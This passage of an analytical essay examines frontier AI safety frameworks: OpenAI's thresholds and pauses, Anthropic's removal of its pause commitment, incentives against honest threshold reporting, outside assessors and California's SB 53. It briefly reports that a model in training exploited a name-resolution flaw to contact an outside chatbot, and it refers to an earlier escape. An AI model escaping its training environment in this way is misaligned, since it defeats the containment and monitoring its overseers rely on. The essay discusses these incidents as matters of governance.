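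Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that companies should be judged on whether they give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed delay can guarantee. Her test is better than counting days, but it requires someone to decide what is reasonable, and in August OpenAI made that decision itself.

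OpenAI's next broad stop came after the release, and no capability threshold required it. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the response. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

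Both of these broad stops followed an actual escape. Two cases at one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that an incident can prompt a developer to take stronger action than its own rating does.

### The framework OpenAI has yet to replace

OpenAI appears not to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, though it has published parts of its thinking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is "working on a framework to codify these practices".

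OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These practices are more specific than the 2025 framework, and a 35-second limit is easy to check. But describing current practice commits the company to less than a rule about what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. Until OpenAI replaces the framework, people will have the same argument about what "halt" means the next time one of its models reaches Critical.

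### Why a costly obligation discourages honesty

Suppose a company privately believes its new model has crossed a threshold. If the company says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone will expose it, which would cost it $1 billion in penalties and lost business. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million.

The more a threshold requires of a company, the stronger the company's reason not to admit that a model has reached it. A company that cares only about money will report that a model has crossed the threshold if doing so means adding filters that cost $50 million, but will keep quiet if it means a three-month pause that costs $3 billion. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in the February 2026 rewrite of its own policy.

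A company can reach a threshold without taking on the promised obligations even if nobody lies. The evidence about a threshold is usually mixed, and staff have to decide whether to run another test or whether a target counts as well defended. If one answer would stop the company's main project, they may ask for more proof before accepting it.

A company also deserves less credit for declaring that a model has reached a threshold when doing so adds little to its obligations. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November, but the only safeguard its framework requires at that level is High security. OpenAI already needed this for biology and cyberattack, so the rating added very little to its obligations.

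The Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of honesty, because it came with a delay. But staying silent would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. The break-in had already drawn attention to what its models could do, and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

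### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main argument is that one company stopping alone would do little to delay a dangerous model. Suppose four companies are equally close to a dangerous ability and the most careful one stops for a year. The other three carry on, so the dangerous model arrives at about the same time anyway, and the careful company has less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. If all four had stopped, the model would have arrived a year later and no company would have fallen behind.

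Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about tripwires in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. He said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. Williams and Freund report that he defended this change partly on practical grounds. Even the ASL-3 protections took great effort to develop, and he believes the highest level on RAND's security scale isn't currently achievable. He also wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", so Anthropic could not count on a law to stop its competitors.

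Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they also think the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

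At first they disliked the change, but they came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which explain its decisions to proceed. But they expect that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause less outcry than a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

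The critics' best point is that Anthropic has not done all that its argument implies it should. If only a rule for everyone can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for one. The argument is also weak because every company can believe it is more careful than the others and make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

The Astra case is a small test of Anthropic's argument. On 14 August, while OpenAI was holding back work, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This fits Anthropic's prediction that companies won't stop for one another. But OpenAI slowed down alone and still released its most capable model in early September, so a company can apparently withstand a delay of a few weeks, though a year would be much harder.

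The change also damaged Anthropic's reputation. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November in "AISN #86" (November 2026).

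Anthropic could answer that it can consistently warn about a race and take part in it if the race would go ahead anyway. That is a fair reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the lost trust of people who supported the company because they believed it would stop. The number of signatures is harder to interpret. Some signatories are safety researchers, who may object to Anthropic's part in the race, while others want AI to develop faster and may object to its warnings.

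### What would make the obligations hold

An outside assessor who doesn't bear the losses from a delay would have less reason to avoid finding one necessary. Outside scrutiny has some precedent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own reports on the July break-in, and OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and safety groups to test Astra. But OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision about safeguards.

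The assessor could be asked only whether the developer has ruled out that the model has reached the threshold. Precautionary activation would then be required instead of optional. An outside assessor could also settle disputes about wording before a release, such as what "in conjunction with" meant in the case of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies would have more reason to keep their promises if the promises were legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would make no difference to a company facing a pause that would cost it $3 billion. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex.

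Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that fears a fine can therefore promise less in its plan.

It may also be unclear which promises are binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in California and the EU. If the promise to halt appears only in the Preparedness Framework, a court might first have to decide whether the law covers it. The current bills in Congress would give a regulator the power to block a release regardless of how the company worded its promises.

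Two companies have also partly tied their commitments to those of their competitors. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, says it may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

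Neither company has promised to pause if the others do. Such a promise would answer Anthropic's main objection, because no company would have to stop alone. The companies would need inspectors who could detect a competitor secretly continuing to train, and probably government approval, since competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate it. OpenAI said it would publish specific proposals soon.
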